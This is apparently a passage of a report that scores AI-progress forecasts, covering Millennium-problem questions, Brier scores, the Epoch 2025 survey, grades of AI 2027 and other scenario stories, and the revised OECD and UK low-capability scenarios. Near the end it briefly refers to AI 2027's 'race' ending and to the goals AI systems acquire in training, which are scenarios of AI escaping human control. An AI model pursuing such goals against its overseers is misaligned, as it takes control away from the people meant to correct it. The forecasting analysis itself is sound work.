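AI had therefore helped to solve two Millennium problems by the end of 2026, but LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof published on the day of OpenAI's announcement couldn't qualify before September 2028.

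The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, had read the rules. He gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The difference shows up in the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the scores are:

- 0.0004 for Mayland's 2%
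- 0.01 for the median expert's 10%
- 0.81 for a forecaster who said 90% because the proofs seemed close

The third forecaster would have understood AI best, despite having the worst understanding of the question. A planner who wants to know when AI will be able to do such mathematics should therefore not rely on these scores alone.

The 2030 question could still resolve yes or no. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029. But it took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would last well past 2030. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. They might hesitate over the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof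 without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

However LEAP's question resolves, other forecasts show that people were surprised by the speed of progress. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Williams reports that in a later LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

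### Scores and their effects

The forecasters in a survey about AI progress in 2025 did much better at predicting benchmark results, perhaps partly because they expected fast progress. Half of the 421 participants thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The organizers recruited most participants through social media and a newsletter. The table shows five results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares the participants' median forecasts with what happened.

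| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

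The participants were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, somewhat too optimistic about software and too pessimistic about security. They made larger errors on revenue, which they underestimated, and public concern, which they overestimated. The survey gave an outdated figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

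Participants also underestimated the risk of AI helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for this risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than company revenue or public concern, partly because forecasters can extend a history of past scores. Revenue depends on a company's prices, customers and competitors as well as its models, and public concern depends on what else people are worried about.

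Some social forecasts were accurate, however. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. They could get this right by predicting little change. Predicting when such effects will begin is a much harder test.

### Scoring the detailed stories

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project credits him with foreseeing chatbots, models that reason in steps, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He predicted at least one advance too late. In the story, AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into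 separate political territories, which has happened much less than he imagined.

The story is hard to score fairly overall. Kokotajlo didn't attach a probability to each event, so readers can choose which sentences to count. People also remember it partly because it proved fairly accurate, while less accurate stories from the same period have few readers. It ends in 2026, before AI takes over AI research, so its success is little evidence about the most disputed part of AI 2027.

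Lifland and Kokotajlo used a more systematic method to grade AI 2027 in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events match the story's speed, and 0.5 means they move half as fast. For example, the story's leading company rises in value from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI had reached $500 billion by October. If it took the full six months from April to October, events moved at about a third of the story's pace.

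OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%. Time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

The overall result depends on how one combines these measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave about 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

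A slower pace translates directly into later dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those points come after

21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 32 / 0.65 = 49 months

or in late 2027 and mid-2029. To allow for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

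They graded their own work, so readers have reason to look for outside checks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review posted in the autumn of 2025, found that reality was about one month behind the story's mid-year predictions. Because the story had been running for only about half a year, that lag is closer to the 65% figure than it sounds. In their own grading, the authors had also judged most of the non-numerical predictions, such as the arrival of unreliable AI agents, to be on schedule.

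The grades have since improved. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the story. In November, they calculated that reality was five months ahead of the story. The two estimates are compatible because the August one uses measures such as benchmark scores and valuations, which reflect all the progress so far, while the November one concerns only how much AI is speeding up progress now. The August estimate also draws on many more measurements, so it would be premature to say that reality has overtaken the story.

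Aschenbrenner's essays have had a mixed record. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* (2026) graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Aschenbrenner could still be right about how fast AI improves, but this error weakens the essays' argument about China, because a country's lead gives it less of an advantage if rivals can download models nearly as good.

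### The lowest tiers, a few years on

The OECD published its four tiers in February 2026, and the time horizon in the lowest, "Progress Stalls", is already out of date. In that tier, AI can complete software tasks of about 4 hours in 2030, but METR had already measured horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

METR used new tasks for its November results, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the change of tasks can't explain the whole gap. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 came from its older tasks, and even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the level at which the OECD's stall begins.

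The OECD's other tiers were also too low in the short run. Applying their growth rates to the 13 months after October 2025 gives horizons of about 7 hours for "slows", 8 hours for "continues" and 9 hours for "accelerates". Even "accelerates" wouldn't reach 27 hours until around August 2027. All four tiers started from the same 137 minutes, so the range between them was still narrow after a year, and the actual horizon was above it.

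This doesn't mean that the "accelerates" tier has come true, since that tier requires AI to match people at most or all cognitive tasks and METR's 27 hours applies only to tasks with checkable answers. AI progress could also still stall. If it stopped in 2027, the best systems of 2030 would resemble those of 2027 instead of those of 2025, so a planner who wants to keep a low case should raise its starting level. The OECD's original stall could still happen in areas such as robotics, where METR's software tasks provide no evidence.

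The UK's lowest scenario has changed in a similar way. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023, included a scenario called "AI Disappoints". The 2026 edition replaced it with "Slow Burn", which also describes 2030.

| | "AI Disappoints" | "Slow Burn" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1 | 1 |
| What AI can do | It has improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s, more slowly than many expected | It outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and writes nearly all code |
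| Safety or security score | 4 | 4 |
| Use or adoption score | 2 | 1 |
| Why it counts as slow | Investors are disappointed and looking for the next big development | Progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected |

The capability score is 1 in both editions, but it stands for much more capable AI in the second. The scores show how a scenario compares with others in the same edition, so readers can't compare them across editions. The adoption scores have the same problem. "Slow Burn" scores lower on adoption than "AI Disappoints", even though weekly users of ChatGPT alone had grown to about 800 million by late 2025.

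The definition of capability changed too. The 2023 edition defined it by how well AI systems would be able to achieve a range of goals, and whether they would be able to interact with the physical world. The 2026 edition defines it by how fast AI will improve beyond today's level and in which areas it will match or exceed humans. The later edition assumes further improvement and lists continued growth in capability among its main findings.

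Their descriptions of existing AI explain why. In 2023 the British team saw only limited abilities in planning, reasoning, memory and mathematics. By 2026 it described systems that work with high autonomy and surpass experts in some areas. It cited METR's finding that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology firms also more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

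AI in 2030 is very unlikely to be as weak as "AI Disappoints" suggests, because companies rarely lose capabilities they have already built. The scenario hasn't technically failed, though, since its date is 2030 and "somewhat" has no exact meaning. The OECD's figure of 4 hours was easier to prove wrong, which is an advantage of putting numbers in a scenario.

A department that tested its plans against "AI Disappoints" in 2024 may have thought it had covered the low end of AI capability for the rest of the decade. Within about two years, real systems were more capable than the ones it had planned for. The 2023 team had warned that parts of its work "may also soon become dated".

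### How far to trust a track record

Most of the predictions that matter for choosing between the worst, base and best cases can't be checked yet. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute reported its results, and the next group will resolve in 2030. One question in that group is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

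Recent underestimates also give an unbalanced picture, because the best score on a benchmark can rise a long way but can't fall. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, so it could fall short of their forecast by at most 5.8 points. It beat the forecast by 37.6 points. A list of the largest errors on such tests will consist mostly of underestimates, even if forecasters overestimate progress about as often.

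Broader collections of forecasts look more balanced. Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier tournament on AI progress at the prediction platform Metaculus and found no evidence that forecasters as a group had been biased toward predicting either fast or slow progress. The investors behind the State of AI Report have graded 69 of their own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. We can't tell from this record whether they were well calibrated, because it doesn't compare the results with stated probabilities. A hit rate of 48% would be poor for predictions they considered nearly certain but excellent for ones they considered very unlikely.

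Forecasters who have underestimated progress may overcorrect. Todd's most optimistic forecast, made after several underestimates, was that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd now thinks it may prove too high. Simon also made his mistake just after seeing computers do something that most people thought required human intelligence.

Even a good record of predicting the speed of AI progress is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about its consequences. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other long-term disasters. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them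 later.

It is difficult to decide whose warnings to believe from benchmark forecasts alone. Someone who correctly predicted Olympiad gold has shown some understanding of how fast AI improves at mathematics. To predict whether fast progress would lead to the "race" or the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, that person would also need to know what goals AI systems acquire in training and how governments would respond, neither of which the benchmark forecasts tested.
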